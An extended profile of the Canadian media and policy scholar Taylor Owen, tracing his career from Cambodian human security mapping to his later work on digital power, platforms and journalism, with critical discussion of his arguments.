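# Taylor Owen: a professional biography, from Oxford to McGill

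## Education, posts and awards

Taylor Owen is a Canadian scholar of media, technology and public policy. He holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications at McGill University in Montreal. At McGill, he is also an associate professor at the Max Bell School of Public Policy and the founding director of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. His work there concerns platform governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how services such as search engines and social networks operate and are held responsible for harm.

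Owen trained as a geographer, and in his first research he measured threats to people's lives in Cambodia. The research was based on the idea of human security, which holds that security policy should protect individual people, and not only states, from grave threats. After this work and before McGill, he earned a doctorate at Oxford, held research posts in Oslo and London, edited an online international affairs magazine, and worked at Columbia University, where he studied the effect of digital technology on journalism.

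The table below lists Owen's career in chronological order, as far as the public record allows. Several posts have no published start or end date, but for some of these, other evidence gives an earliest or latest possible date.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | BA in geography and philosophy, Bishop's University |
| 2001–2003 | MA in geography, University of British Columbia (UBC) |
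| 2004 | Postgraduate fellow, Yale Genocide Studies Program |
| Until 2004 | Research assistant, Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) |
| Probably from 2004; end date not public | DPhil, University of Oxford (Trudeau Scholar, 2006) |
| Probably after April 2006 | Research fellow, London School of Economics (LSE) |
| 2011 or later | Banting Postdoctoral Fellow, UBC |
| Before the UBC professorship | Research director, Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Columbia University |
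| Until the end of 2018 | Assistant professor of digital media and global affairs, UBC |
| From January 2019 | Associate professor and Beaverbrook Chair, McGill University |
| October 2025 | Member, Government of Canada AI Strategy Task Force |

### Geography, Cambodia and Oslo

Owen comes from British Columbia and took his first degree in Quebec, according to *Cliopatria Welcomes Taylor Owen* (2006), which the History News Network published when he joined its group blog on history. He studied geography and philosophy at Bishop's University from 1996 to 2000, according to *Taylor Owen*, a staff page that the Peace Research Institute Oslo keeps for historical reasons. The institute, a former employer of his, studies the causes of war and the conditions for peace. The staff page also lists two undated early jobs: an internship in the evaluation unit of the International Development Research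 Centre, a Canadian body that funds research in poorer countries, and work on a "wellbeing assessment" of British Columbia's central coast.

Owen then studied for a master's degree at UBC in Vancouver from 2001 to 2003. He divided his time between the geography department and the Liu Institute for Global Issues, a UBC research centre, where he contributed to a report on the long-term consequences of carpet bombing and landmines in Cambodia. A research award from the Canadian International Development Agency paid for fieldwork, and he spent October 2002 to January 2003 at the Cambodia Development Resource Institute gathering material for his master's thesis, *Measuring human security* (2003). He graduated in November 2003.

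In 2004, Owen held a postgraduate fellowship in Yale University's Genocide Studies Program. That year he also left PRIO, where he had been a research assistant at the Centre for the Study of Civil War. Canada's foreign ministry and a program for young leaders at the International Institute for Sustainable Development had funded the Oslo post.

The year 2004 is best read as the end of Owen's staff job at PRIO, since he went on working with people at the institute for some years afterwards. In April 2006 the History News Network still described him as a research associate of both PRIO and the Liu Institute, and as book review editor of *Security Dialogue*, the journal in which he had published his proposal for defining human security in 2004. PRIO's bibliography of his work contains 18 items, seven of them from 2004, and continues to a 2009 conference paper on the treaty that divides the waters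 of the Indus.

By then, while still a doctoral student, he had also written policy reports with the Canadian, Norwegian and Cambodian governments and with the United Nations. He began working on digital policy much later.

### The Oxford doctorate and the Trudeau Scholarship

Owen's highest degree is a DPhil (Doctor of Philosophy) from Jesus College, Oxford. DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD. The title does not mean that he studied philosophy there, although he had studied it at Bishop's.

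Owen probably began his doctorate at Oxford in 2004. PRIO's page gives that as the year he left PRIO and describes him as a DPhil candidate, though the page may have been updated after he had gone. The Trudeau Foundation's *Taylor Owen* entry lists him among its 2006 Scholars, but 2006 is likely the year of the award and need not be the year he started, since the scholarship goes to people who have enrolled in a doctoral program or are about to. The History News Network's profile supports this, as it placed him at Oxford in April 2006, two months before the foundation announced that year's scholars.

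The scholarship came from the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, an independent charity founded in 2001 as a memorial to the former prime minister. In 2002 the Government of Canada endowed it with a fund for advanced research in the humanities and human sciences, according to the foundation's *Engaged leadership*. In 2006 the foundation chose 15 scholars, each of whom could receive up to $200,000 (Canadian) over four years and a mentor from public life, according to UBC Reports' *Trio Wins Trudeau Scholarships* (2006). Only one of the 15 was at Oxford that year. This must have been Owen, since his is the only 2006 name on the list of past winners in *Robyn Sneath*, a 2013 University of Oxford news item about a later recipient.

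The foundation considered more than academic results. Its 2013 criteria, as reproduced by the University of Oxford, also required candidates to show that they could engage in lively exchange with other scholars and wanted to contribute to public dialogue. If the 2006 criteria were similar, Owen was a natural candidate because he was already blogging and writing for governments.

Biographies of Owen give his doctoral degree and university, but not the title of his thesis, the year he finished or his supervisor's name. They also differ slightly on the discipline. McGill University's *Taylor Owen* page lists "International Relations, Geography", and the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank where he is a fellow, lists the same two fields on its own *Taylor Owen* page. Oxford's list of Trudeau Scholars gives only geography for Owen and puts two other people under international relations,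 so the university evidently treated the fields as separate. He may have written a thesis on international relations while belonging to the geography school, which would fit his research at the time, but this is a guess.

Owen was still a doctoral candidate in April 2006 and must have finished the degree by the time he took up a postdoctoral fellowship at UBC, in 2011 or later. Four years of Trudeau funding, counted from 2006, would have ended in 2010.

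### London, Vancouver and New York

At the London School of Economics, Owen held a research fellowship in the Center for Global Governance, according to his HuffPost author biography, which gives no dates for the post. The History News Network did not list the LSE among his affiliations in April 2006, which suggests that he went there later, either during his doctorate or soon after. He was still publishing on his first subject in 2014, when the *Routledge Handbook of Human Security*, which he edited with Mary Martin, came out.

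Owen returned to UBC on a Banting Postdoctoral Fellowship. Postdoctoral fellowships pay researchers who have finished a doctorate, usually for a few years before a permanent academic job. Prime Minister Stephen Harper announced the Banting program in July 2010, with a budget of $45 million over five years, and the Government of Canada (2011) named the first 70 fellows in September 2011. Each received $70,000 a year for two years. The fellowships are named after Sir Frederick Banting, the Canadian physician who discovered insulin with Charles Best, and three federal research councils distribute the money. McGill's biographies call Owen "a Trudeau and Banting scholar", but the Trudeau was a different kind of award, which supported him as a doctoral student.

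In these years Owen also began to hold several positions at once. He was founding editor-in-chief of OpenCanada.org, the international affairs site of the Canadian International Council, and research director of the Munk Debates, a Toronto series of public debates on large political questions. He then went to Columbia University to direct research at its Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and set up and ran a program there on how digital technology was changing the practice of journalism.

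Owen then returned from Columbia to UBC for a second time. The Canadian Journalism Foundation reported that he would join the university's journalism school in July as an assistant professor, the usual entry rank for a North American academic. None of his three degrees is in journalism, so the appointment rested on his work since completing them. Peter Klein, the school's director, called him "an example of the kind of journalist we want to produce". Owen was also a senior fellow at the Columbia Journalism School, and he stayed at UBC until the end of 2018.

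His books on digital technology and foreign policy appeared in the same period, but the biographies give conflicting dates for two of them. Oxford University Press published *Disruptive Power* in 2015, though some biographies give 2014. *Journalism After Snowden*, which Owen edited with Emily Bell of Columbia, came out from Columbia University Press in 2017, though several biographies give 2016. The biographies agree that *The World Won't Wait*, a collection on Canadian foreign policy that he edited with Roland Paris, came out from the University of Toronto Press in 2015. McGill expected another book with Bell, for Yale University Press, in 2019. Later biographies gave 2021 and then 2022, and none records that it came out.

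Two of Owen's other honours relate more to his public policy work than to his scholarship. The first is the Action Canada Fellowship, though the biographies do not give the year he held it. According to Action Canada's *Our History*, the businessman Sam Belzberg and Jack Blaney, the president of Simon Fraser University, created the fellowship in 2003 to support what they saw as the country's next generation of leaders, and it took in a new group every year for more than a decade. The second is the Emerging Leader Award, which Owen received from the Public Policy Forum in 2016. According to the forum's *Awards* page, the prize began in 2005 and goes to young Canadians, early in their careers, who show leadership in public policy and civic discourse. The forum and Action Canada joined forces in 2017, so both honours now come from much the same circle of people in Canadian public life. They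 are better evidence of Owen's standing in that circle than of how other researchers regarded his work.

### McGill and the Beaverbrook Chair

On 6 November 2018, McGill University announced in *Leading digital media scholar, Taylor Owen, appointed to McGill's Max Bell School* (2018) that Owen would arrive in January 2019 as an associate professor and holder of the Beaverbrook Chair. He was the first full-time appointment at the Max Bell School, which was then launching a master's degree in public policy. The university wanted him to teach in the new program and make the school an international centre for discussion of media, technology and democracy.

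A named chair of this kind is a professorship funded by a donor's gift, which the university invests to support successive holders of the post. The donor was the Beaverbrook Canadian Foundation, which Lord Beaverbrook established in 1960 by an Act of the Canadian Parliament. Beaverbrook, born William Maxwell Aitken, grew up in New Brunswick and made his career in business in Montreal before he moved to Britain and entered Parliament there. He bought the *Daily Express* and the *Evening Standard*, founded the *Sunday Express*, and ran aircraft production in Winston Churchill's wartime cabinet. By the time he died in 1964, the *Daily Express* was reaching 4.5 million people a day. His fortune now supports research on the companies that have taken over much of the distribution of news, although the chair's title covers media, ethics and communications in general.

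In the McGill Reporter interview *In conversation with Taylor Owen, digital media scholar*, Owen said he hoped to make the school a bridge between scholarship, civil society, industry and government. He also said he thought that what a scholar has to do to affect policy changes as the policy develops. Getting an issue onto a government's agenda takes activism, and winning support for action means writing and speaking for a broad audience. The scholar then helps officials develop the policy and finally assesses, rigorously, how it has worked. Owen admitted that this is "not always easy". He did not discuss how awkward it is for scholars to judge the results of a policy they have campaigned for and helped to write.

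When McGill appointed him, Owen was already on the board of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute where he later became a senior fellow. He also sat on the Governing Council of the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, one of the three federal councils that deliver the Banting fellowships. McGill University reported his appointment to the AI Strategy Task Force in *Professor Taylor Owen Appointed to Government of Canada AI Strategy Task Force* (2025). The task force brought together members from industry, universities and civil society to advise Ottawa on a renewed national strategy. He was to advise on the safety of AI systems and public confidence in their use.

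## Human security and the mapping of Cambodia

Owen took the central idea of his early research, human security, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* introduced the concept, which ties security to people rather than territory and to development rather than arms. The Cold War had recently ended, governments expected to spend less on their armed forces, and UNDP wanted some of the savings to go into a global human security fund.

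Owen summarised the concept of human security and proposed his own version in a 2004 article for UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. UNDP wanted to protect people both from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression and from sudden calamities. It divided human security into seven areas: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. Traditional security policy had concentrated on war between states. In Owen's view, this focus had hidden other dangers, because the balance between the superpowers kept states fairly stable while people went on dying from proxy wars, disease, hunger and disasters.

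### Broad and narrow definitions

Almost any serious misfortune fits somewhere in UNDP's seven areas, and supporters of human security soon disagreed about how much of the list to keep. Broad definitions include disease, hunger and natural disasters. Narrow ones include only violence, such as civil war, landmines and small arms. Gasper's *Concepts of Human Security* (2011) places Japan's government on the broad side and the governments of Canada and Norway on the narrow side, although Canada sometimes used broader language.

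Owen preferred a broad definition but credited advocates of a narrow one for their results. Most of the policy successes governments had achieved in the name of human security, including the treaty banning landmines and the International Criminal Court, concerned violence.

A research argument for the narrow view also came from UBC's Liu Institute, where Owen had worked as a student. A team there was preparing an annual *Human Security Report* that would cover only violence. They wanted to study how poverty and violence affect each other, which is hard if poverty already counts as a form of insecurity, because researchers would partly be comparing poverty with itself. Owen replied in a footnote that this problem arises only when researchers add all the threats together. If they measure each threat separately, they can still compare poverty with violence.

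### The threshold-based definition

Owen wanted to end this dispute, which he called "self-destructive". Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, summarised 21 commentaries on the concept in the journal *Security Dialogue* and then proposed a threshold-based definition, under which a threat counts because of its severity, whatever its cause. His argument, drawn from this and his other articles of the time, runs roughly as follows:

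Premise 1: Security policy should protect individual people, and not only states.

Disease kills far more people than violence does. Owen put deaths from communicable disease at 18 million a year and deaths from violence at several hundred thousand.

Premise 3: A death matters equally whether it comes from a flood or a gun.

Conclusion: Severity, not cause, should decide what counts as a threat to human security.

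Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone can accept Owen's death figures and still think that security policy is about people who mean to do harm. Unlike a flood, a hostile army studies its opponent's defences and changes its plans, so the two call for different expertise. Owen agreed that different harms need very different responses. In his view, calling tuberculosis a security threat raises its priority but still leaves treatment to doctors.

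Owen borrowed wording for his definition from the Commission on Human Security, an international panel that reported in 2003. By this definition, human security protects the "vital core" of people's lives, meaning a minimum level of survival, from "critical and pervasive" threats. He sorted the threats into six categories, which are UNDP's seven areas without community security. He left that one out because he thought the integrity of a culture, though important, was not a matter of survival.

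Two hypothetical floods illustrate Owen's definition. One covers some rice fields for a week, while the other drowns hundreds of people and destroys the harvest that a province lives on. A narrow definition of human security excludes both because neither is an act of violence, while UNDP's list could include both under environmental security. Under Owen's definition, only the catastrophic flood is a human security threat, and the minor one remains a problem for the agencies that normally deal with drainage and crop losses.

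Owen applied the same test to human rights. An isolated abuse, such as one unlawful arrest, is a matter for the courts. Mass abuses against a group clearly meet the threshold, but he thought suppression of religious freedom usually would not. An abuse has to endanger lives as well as be widespread, and a government can suppress a religion systematically for decades without killing anyone.

Owen wrote that "security" should apply only to "imminent disasters". This part of his definition fits poorly with his main example, communicable disease, which kills enormous numbers of people every year without any sudden event. The two are compatible if "imminent" refers to the danger facing each patient, but then many ordinary illnesses also count as security threats.

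### Vagueness and the choice of threshold

The political scientist Roland Paris, who later edited *The World Won't Wait* with Owen, had already made the best-known criticism of human security. In *Human Security*, Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and said it gave little help to officials choosing between competing goals. He suggested keeping it only as a label for a broad category of research.

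Owen's threshold answers part of this objection because it gives officials a reason to exclude some threats, but it does not specify how serious a threat must be to count. In *Human Insecurity*, an article in a Cambodian development journal, Owen (2003) cited figures showing that natural disasters killed 402 people in Cambodia in 2000 and affected almost 8.9 million. Disasters killed few people compared with disease, but they affected most of the country. Owen's definition covers threats that "take or seriously threaten lives", and it is unclear how many of those 8.9 million people faced a threat that serious.

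Gary King and Christopher Murray, whose work Gasper describes, tried to be more exact. They measured human security as the number of years a person can expect to live without falling below a critical level in any key area of life. They suggested income, health, education, political freedom and democracy as areas for international comparison. This produces a number, but someone still has to choose the areas and the critical levels.

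In 2010 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that she had tried the threshold approach with a class of undergraduates. She found that it helped narrow down the threats a policy might address, but that the choice would "always remain contested" and the approach gave no guidance on how to respond to those threats. She preferred to ask whether a policy followed certain principles, such as respect for human rights and attention to the needs of the people it affects. Her first objection also applies to narrow definitions, since their supporters have to decide how much violence makes a security problem. Her second seems right, and Owen's definition needs to be combined with another theory to guide action.

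Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong argued for the narrow view in a 2006 book. According to Gasper, who strongly disagrees with them, they reserved "security" for protection from deliberate violence and excluded environmental change and health. They thought the concept could not be used to set priorities if it covered such large fields. Gasper replies that a threshold solves this problem because it admits only the gravest health problems. He also cites against them Owen's 2005 remark that supporters of narrow definitions turn to the individual in theory but in practice ignore most of what kills individuals.

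This is a good reply to the worry about priorities. It is less effective against the view that deliberate violence is a distinct kind of problem, because death counts don't show what the word "security" should cover.

### From interviews to maps

Owen relied on people who knew the region to set the threshold. The possible threats in the world are endless, but far fewer apply to any one country. He rejected two easier methods. Researchers who write their own list of threats bring in their own biases, and those who use whatever data they can find will measure what large institutions already care about.

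Cambodia suited this approach because its people were still in great danger even though the country was at peace. In the 2003 article, Owen cited World Health Organization (WHO) figures for 2000 of 336,000 deaths from tuberculosis, 58,000 from violence and 2,000 from war, which he presented as figures for Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. But the three countries had fewer than 100 million people combined, so the tuberculosis figure probably covers a much larger WHO region. The figures support his general point that disease killed far more people than war, but they are weak evidence about Cambodia.

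His method had four steps:

1. **Choose the threats.** Owen interviewed 65 researchers, development workers and government officials about the most serious threats in each of his six categories. Their answers produced a list of 16 entries, including poverty, malaria, floods, landmines, sex trafficking and corruption.
2. **Collect data tied to places.** Each record had to refer to an area, such as a village, commune or province, or to a point on a map. It could come from a survey, a statistical study or a satellite image.
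3. **Put the data into a Geographic Information System (GIS).** This is software that stores data by location, so that different data sets can be laid over one another on a map. Each threat became one layer.
4. **Compare the layers.** Overlays show hotspots, where several severe threats overlap. Correlations show which threats tend to occur in the same places.

Bias remained a problem despite the interviews, because Owen consulted mostly professionals, and villagers might have given different answers. The interviewees also seem to have applied the threshold loosely. Corruption does great damage, but it is not obviously a critical threat to survival in the way malaria is.

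Owen's master's thesis, finished later in 2003, covers 13 threats rather than 16. He may have merged some entries, but missing data probably also shaped the final list, since in the earlier article he had found data for only "most" of the 16.

The following example of an overlay is invented. It covers six communes and three threats.

| Commune | Landmines | Poverty | Dengue fever | Number of high threats |
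|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | High | 3 |
| B | High | High | Low | 2 |
| C | High | Low | Low | 1 |
| D | Low | High | Low | 1 |
| E | Low | Low | High | 1 |
| F | Low | Low | Low | 0 |

Commune A is a hotspot because all three threats are high there. Whether B is one depends on how many threats the researcher requires. Mines and poverty may also be linked, since two of the three heavily mined communes in the table are poor, compared with one of the other three. With only six communes, the difference could easily be chance.

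Counting threats in this way treats them as equal. Communes C and E have the same score, even if mines in C kill ten times as many people as dengue does in E. This fits poorly with a definition based on severity, and fixing it would require weighting each threat by the harm it does.

Hotspots let Owen ask whether several moderate problems in one place can harm people as much as a single emergency, a question he could not answer with separate maps. If so, aid agencies that respond only to emergencies will overlook some of the people in greatest need.

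### What the Cambodian studies found

The thesis found that places with many landmines also tended to have high levels of poverty, dengue fever, HIV/AIDS, domestic violence and gun injuries. Poverty was also correlated with dengue and domestic violence. In *Toward Modeling Regionally Specific Human Security Using GIS*, Owen and Slaymaker (2005) later demonstrated the method using poverty, dengue and tuberculosis, and located the parts of Cambodia where all three overlapped.

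Owen wrote in the thesis that the correlations did not prove causation and only justified further research. The link between mines and poverty, for example, has several possible explanations. Mines may make people poor by keeping them off farmland. Poor districts may also wait longest to have their mines cleared. Or fighting may have lasted longest in remote areas, which would have been poor anyway because they are far from roads and markets.

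Correlations between places also cannot show that the same households suffer from both problems. The 13 threats form 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level about four would appear related by chance even if none were.

PRIO's *Human Security Analysis* is a funding proposal for the last stage of a project that ran from 2004 to 2006. By that stage, the researchers had data on about 1,600 communes, in what they described as the largest database of its kind on Cambodia. They planned to give the database to Cambodian ministries and aid organisations and train people there to use it. They also planned to model four kinds of violence: domestic violence, serious crime, land conflicts and injuries from mines and other unexploded weapons.

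The most ambitious of the published studies was *A Semi-Parametric Spatial Regression Approach to Post-War Human Security* (2008), by Aldo Benini, Owen and the statistician Håvard Rue. It used three years of government records of serious crime, domestic violence and land disputes from more than 13,000 villages and city neighbourhoods. The study estimated how these conflicts varied with the legacy of the war, poverty, competition for resources, how urban a place was and the quality of its government.

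A regression of this kind estimates the effect of one factor while holding the other measured factors constant. A spatial regression also accounts for how neighbouring villages tend to resemble each other, so 13,000 villages provide fewer than 13,000 independent pieces of evidence. "Semi-parametric" means that the researchers did not assume every relationship was a straight line.

Many of the relationships were not linear. Better government was associated with less conflict only where public services had already reached a high level, and the researchers doubted that most communities would reach that level soon. They therefore concluded that programs aimed at particular types of conflict might be worthwhile.

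The regression does not establish cause either, and Benini and colleagues acknowledged the main reason, which statisticians call endogeneity. Poverty may lead to violence, but violence may also make people poorer, and an unmeasured factor may lead to both. They expected the problem to become more manageable once newer poverty estimates were available. With estimates from two dates, researchers can at least check whether poverty changed before violence did. Official records are another difficulty, since a village with a diligent local government may record more violence simply because it keeps better records.

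The 2008 study also moved somewhat towards the narrow side of the earlier debate. It treated violence as the outcome and poverty as a possible explanation, as the *Human Security Report* team had wanted to do.

### The American bombing

Owen also researched the US bombing of Cambodia, partly with the historian Ben Kiernan, and the two published a magazine article about it in 2006. This account relies on Owen's 2004 article and PRIO's records rather than on the 2006 article. Those records list the earlier UBC report on carpet bombing and landmines that he contributed to.

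In the 2004 article for UNIDIR, Owen reported a strong correlation between the intensity of the bombing and the severity of poverty. He cited this in support of broad definitions of human security, since a study of violence alone would miss the connection. But the areas the United States bombed most heavily may already have been poorer than others, and checking this would require prewar data.

### The term falls out of favour

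By 2010 the institutions that had made human security popular were losing interest in it. Martin and Owen (2010), in *The second generation of human security*, argued that the UN ran into difficulties because it had never been clear about what the term meant, had blurred the line between its human rights and development work, and had stretched the concept too far. According to a passage that Carpenter quotes, the term was on an informal government blacklist in Canada, which suggests a political decision more than a conceptual problem.

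Martin and Owen thought the European Union was taking over as the main supporter of human security, and they saw similar ideas in American military thinking about protecting civilian populations. They advised the EU to be clear about its definition and aims, and to concentrate on making individuals more secure instead of adding to the list of threats. They suggested using a threshold and a set of guiding principles to do this. In 2004 Owen had presented the threshold as a way to keep the concept broad, but he and Martin now recommended it mainly to keep the concept under control.

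Their hopes for the EU were probably too high. Martin was close to the subject, having coordinated the study group that advised the EU's foreign policy chief on human security from 2006 to 2010. In *The European Union's Human Security Discourse*, Christou used documents and interviews with officials to test whether the EU was adopting the concept. He found that EU policies often reflected the principles of human security, but the concept had not become the basis of EU strategy. Officials still found it ambiguous, and some felt that the EU was already doing the same work under other names.

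The UN, meanwhile, went back to the term. In openDemocracy's *Back to the future for 'human security'*, Martin described a 2012 General Assembly resolution that endorsed a broad version, covering poverty, disease and the environment as well as conflict. She was disappointed that the resolution left human security mainly to national governments and that a 2013 UN meeting on it avoided the war in Syria. UNDP was still using the concept in the *2022 Special Report on Human Security*.

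Owen wrote in 2004 that supporters of human security had to agree on a single definition if the concept was to have any real influence, but they never did. Gasper's paper became a chapter in Owen and Martin's *Routledge Handbook of Human Security*, which some records date to 2013 rather than 2014. In the chapter, Gasper describes human security as a family of concepts and expects different users to keep defining it in their own ways.

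## Digital power and journalism at OpenCanada, Columbia and UBC

Owen came to digital media through foreign policy. From 2011 he edited an online magazine about international affairs, and in 2015 he published a book on how digital technology was changing the field. During those years he also began researching journalism at Columbia University.

Owen's work on digital power has some continuity with his work on Cambodia. He had argued that security policy should protect people as well as states, and he now argued that people could act in international affairs without states. Someone could accept either claim without the other, though, because the first is about whom policy should serve and the second is about who has power.

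### OpenCanada.org

The Canadian International Council launched OpenCanada.org in June 2011, with Owen as founding editor-in-chief. The council dates from 1928 and has 20 branches where volunteers hold talks on foreign affairs, according to its home page in 2026. It also publishes a scholarly journal, but hoped to reach a wider audience with the new site. Brenna Mackay, in *Carleton's Michael Petrou Named Editor-in-Chief of Open Canada*, describes the site's mission as "engaging everyday Canadians in national conversations on global affairs".

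The site ran analysis, commentary and multimedia features, thousands of articles in all according to the undated profile *Open Canada*. It also produced series with partners, including Arctic Deeply with News Deeply and the Lind Initiative with UBC. In 2013 it won two gold medals and the Content of the Year prize at the Canadian Online Publishing Awards.

Some contributors had held senior government posts. John Adams, who had run the Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's electronic intelligence agency, discussed how to balance security and privacy in online counterterrorism in *Terrorism, the Internet, and the Security/Privacy Conundrum* (2014). Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents about that agency's surveillance in 2013, and the CIC was about to hold a conference called "The Electronic Surveillance State". A foreign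 policy magazine could hardly avoid digital technology by then, so Owen's change of subject was probably less abrupt than it looks from a list of his posts.

He also kept working on Canadian foreign policy. In May 2014 he and Roland Paris organised the Ottawa Forum, a two-day conference that the CIC hosted with the Centre for International Policy Studies, as CIPS's *Natalie Brender* page records. In a newspaper article soon afterwards, *Imaging a More Ambitious Canada*, Owen and Paris (2014) pointed out that Ottawa had not reviewed its foreign policy for nearly a decade, during which China had risen, energy markets had changed and the Arab uprisings had taken place. Their 2015 collection, *The World Won't Wait*, is about how Canada should adapt its foreign policy to such changes.

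The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a separate institute in Waterloo, Ontario, managed OpenCanada from 2015 to 2020 and returned it to the CIC. The software index Ecosyste.ms still lists CIGI's archived code for the site, with a notice of the transfer. In November 2020 Michael Petrou, who teaches history and journalism at Carleton University, became editor-in-chief, according to Masthead's *Open Canada names new editor* (2020).

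Petrou wanted to publish people who rarely appear at foreign policy conferences. In his Nieman Reports article *Open Canada Covers Foreign Affairs with a Human Touch*, he described a package of stories about the 25,000 Syrian refugees who had arrived in Canada five years earlier, written by one of them. He admitted that Canadians are a difficult audience for foreign news. A magazine had once run his reporting on a conflict in Chad as its cover story, and very few people picked up the issue. The CIC was still publishing Open Canada in 2026.

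### The argument of *Disruptive Power*

In *Disruptive Power* (2015), Owen used "disruptive" to describe a shift in the balance of power between citizens and states, though Library Journal's review of the book remarked that the word was already a cliché of the technology business. The book's chapters cover dissent, money, humanitarian work, diplomacy and automated violence, among other subjects. Utah Public Radio's *Disruptive Power in the Digital Age on Tuesday's Access Utah* (2015) introduced the book with examples including WikiLeaks, Bitcoin, the Arab Spring and the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government.

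The publisher's description on NetGalley outlines the start of the argument. A review essay by the political theorist David Runciman (2015), *Rescuing Democracy in the Age of the Internet*, covers the rest. Together they give four steps:

1. For about a century, governments, international organisations and corporations controlled international affairs. Power was concentrated in the state, and individuals found it expensive or impossible to act without such institutions.
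2. Digital networks remove much of that difficulty. People can now organise, publish and send money to each other directly.
3. States use the same technology to strengthen their own power, above all through surveillance.
4. This sets connected citizens against a controlling state, and the struggle could do lasting damage to democracy.

Owen concluded that states should accept more disruption and transparency despite the risks. He did not want to abolish hierarchy, because states must provide security and cannot do so amid constant disruption.

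For the second step, Owen drew on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who held that connection had replaced representation as the main source of power. In representative politics, voters give power to representatives, who make decisions for them. In a network, people deal with each other directly. Bitcoin, for example, lets two strangers exchange money without a bank or a government's currency.

Live video is one of the book's hopeful examples. People far from a war once depended on reporters to describe it, but someone there can now broadcast it from a phone or a wearable camera. Owen quoted Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness, who thought such video could help viewers empathise with the people they were watching.

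The NSA, by contrast, wanted to monitor as much of the world's online communication as possible, and Snowden's documents included the slogan "Collect it All". Activists who find each other online also leave records, and computers can search these for patterns on a scale human agents could never manage. The third step of the argument is therefore that the technology that frees people in the second step also exposes them to surveillance.

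### Objections to the book

Many governments adapted quickly. According to an article about social media published by PRIO, Owen's former employer, autocratic rulers who controlled access to the internet developed tools to monitor, manipulate and censor what people said online instead of simply giving in to their critics. The article cites the civil war in Syria as an example.

Owen had made a similar point near the end of his book, which is not the subject of the article. He wrote that the state's growing sophistication gave "reason to question the narrative of empowerment" in the earlier chapters. The *Review of 'Disruptive power' on 'Goodreads'*, by a frustrated reader, notes that this comes on page 184 of 210. The complaint seems fair, but it is about the book's order more than its argument, which already includes the state's response.

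Runciman's criticism about companies is more serious. Owen acknowledged that digital technology creates new hierarchies, but he paid little attention to firms such as Facebook. Runciman pointed out that Facebook lets its users connect freely while the company itself is secretive and closed to outsiders. Protesters who organise there may escape a government's control, but they depend on a company that can change its rules whenever it likes, so an account of only citizens and states is incomplete.

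Runciman also thought the book lacked a theory of democracy. Owen treated representation as a form of state control, which made it hard to explain how a connected public and an effective government could work together. Runciman preferred the political theorist Nadia Urbinati's view that representative institutions allow people to hold many different opinions while the government still reaches single decisions, which it can later revise.

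The two men also disagreed about Barack Obama's 2009 Cairo speech, which appealed directly to Muslims around the world. Owen thought the speech achieved little because American policy in the Middle East did not change to match it. Runciman thought it failed because it asked listeners only for their approval. He compared it to Woodrow Wilson's 1919 appeal to the Italian people, which bypassed their government. One speech cannot settle the disagreement because both explanations fit the same disappointing result. Runciman is more convincing on live video. He says Owen never explained how empathy for people on a screen would lead to political action.

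### Columbia and UBC

Owen's work on journalism began when he was research director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism. Emily Bell has directed the center since its founding in 2010, according to its *Who We Are* page. The center studies the economics and culture of digital journalism, trains journalists and funds research on newsrooms and technology companies.

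Owen and Bell edited *Journalism After Snowden: The Future of the Free Press in the Surveillance State*, according to Owen's Columbia Journalism Review author page. Its central question is how the press can stay free when governments can monitor reporters and their sources. Surveillance can stop a story without censorship, because officials who fear that an agency can trace their calls may never contact a reporter.

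When Owen moved to UBC's journalism school, the Canadian Journalism Foundation described his field as global studies and digital media, and later biographies call it digital media and global affairs. The post let him continue working on both subjects. A 2015 conference biography also lists him as director of the International Relations and Digital Technology Projects, which studied how information technology and international affairs affect each other.

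### *The Platform Press*

While at UBC, Owen wrote *The Platform Press* (2017) with Bell, a long Tow Center study of the companies that Runciman thought Owen had neglected. It examines how platforms such as Facebook and Google, which carry and rank what other people publish, were taking over the work of news publishers. Bell and Owen thought this was affecting American journalism even more than the move from print to digital had.

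The research team interviewed more than 70 people over 12 months and held two private roundtables, one for academics and one for social media managers from news organisations. It also counted what publishers posted on each platform during four weeks, roughly three months apart. By the last count, the sample had 14 news outlets, including CNN, *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and BuzzFeed.

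The researchers divided the posts into two types. A "native" post lets people read the whole article inside a platform such as Facebook or Apple News. A "networked" post links to the publisher's site. The following figures are for the week beginning 6 February 2017.

| Publisher | Total posts | Native posts | Articles on Apple News |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1,673 | 16% | 74 |
| *The Huffington Post* | 1,655 | 66% | 695 |
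| CNN | 2,811 | 59% | 1,016 |

The *Times* and *The Huffington Post* posted almost equally often, but the *Times* mostly used platforms to bring readers back to its own site, where it could sell them subscriptions. CNN posted about 70% more than either. (Bell and Owen put the difference at around 40%, which is how far the other two fell short of CNN.)

Business models only partly explain why publishers differed in their use of Instant Articles, a format that displayed whole news stories inside Facebook's app. The format accounted for 3% of the links that *The Wall Street Journal* posted on Facebook and 94% of *The Huffington Post*'s, which fits the theory that publishers with subscribers are less willing to host their stories on Facebook. But *The Washington Post* also sold subscriptions, and 96% of its links used the format, while Vice News did not use it at all.

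The counts measure how much publishers posted, but not how many people read it or how much money it earned. The researchers added outlets and platforms along the way, which makes the four weeks harder to compare. Small local publishers appear only in the interviews, although Bell and Owen were especially worried about them.

### What publishers lose

Bell and Owen mainly argue that publishers gain readers through platforms but lose control over the relationship with them. When someone reads an article inside Facebook, Facebook learns what that person reads and can use the information to sell advertising, while the publisher sees much less. Haile Owusu, the chief data scientist at the news site Mashable, told the researchers that this made it impossible to work out the long-term value of Instant Articles.

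Publishers also lose recognition. The study cites American Press Institute research in which only two in ten people could remember the source of a news story they had seen on Facebook. This is a problem for any publisher that hopes to turn readers into subscribers.

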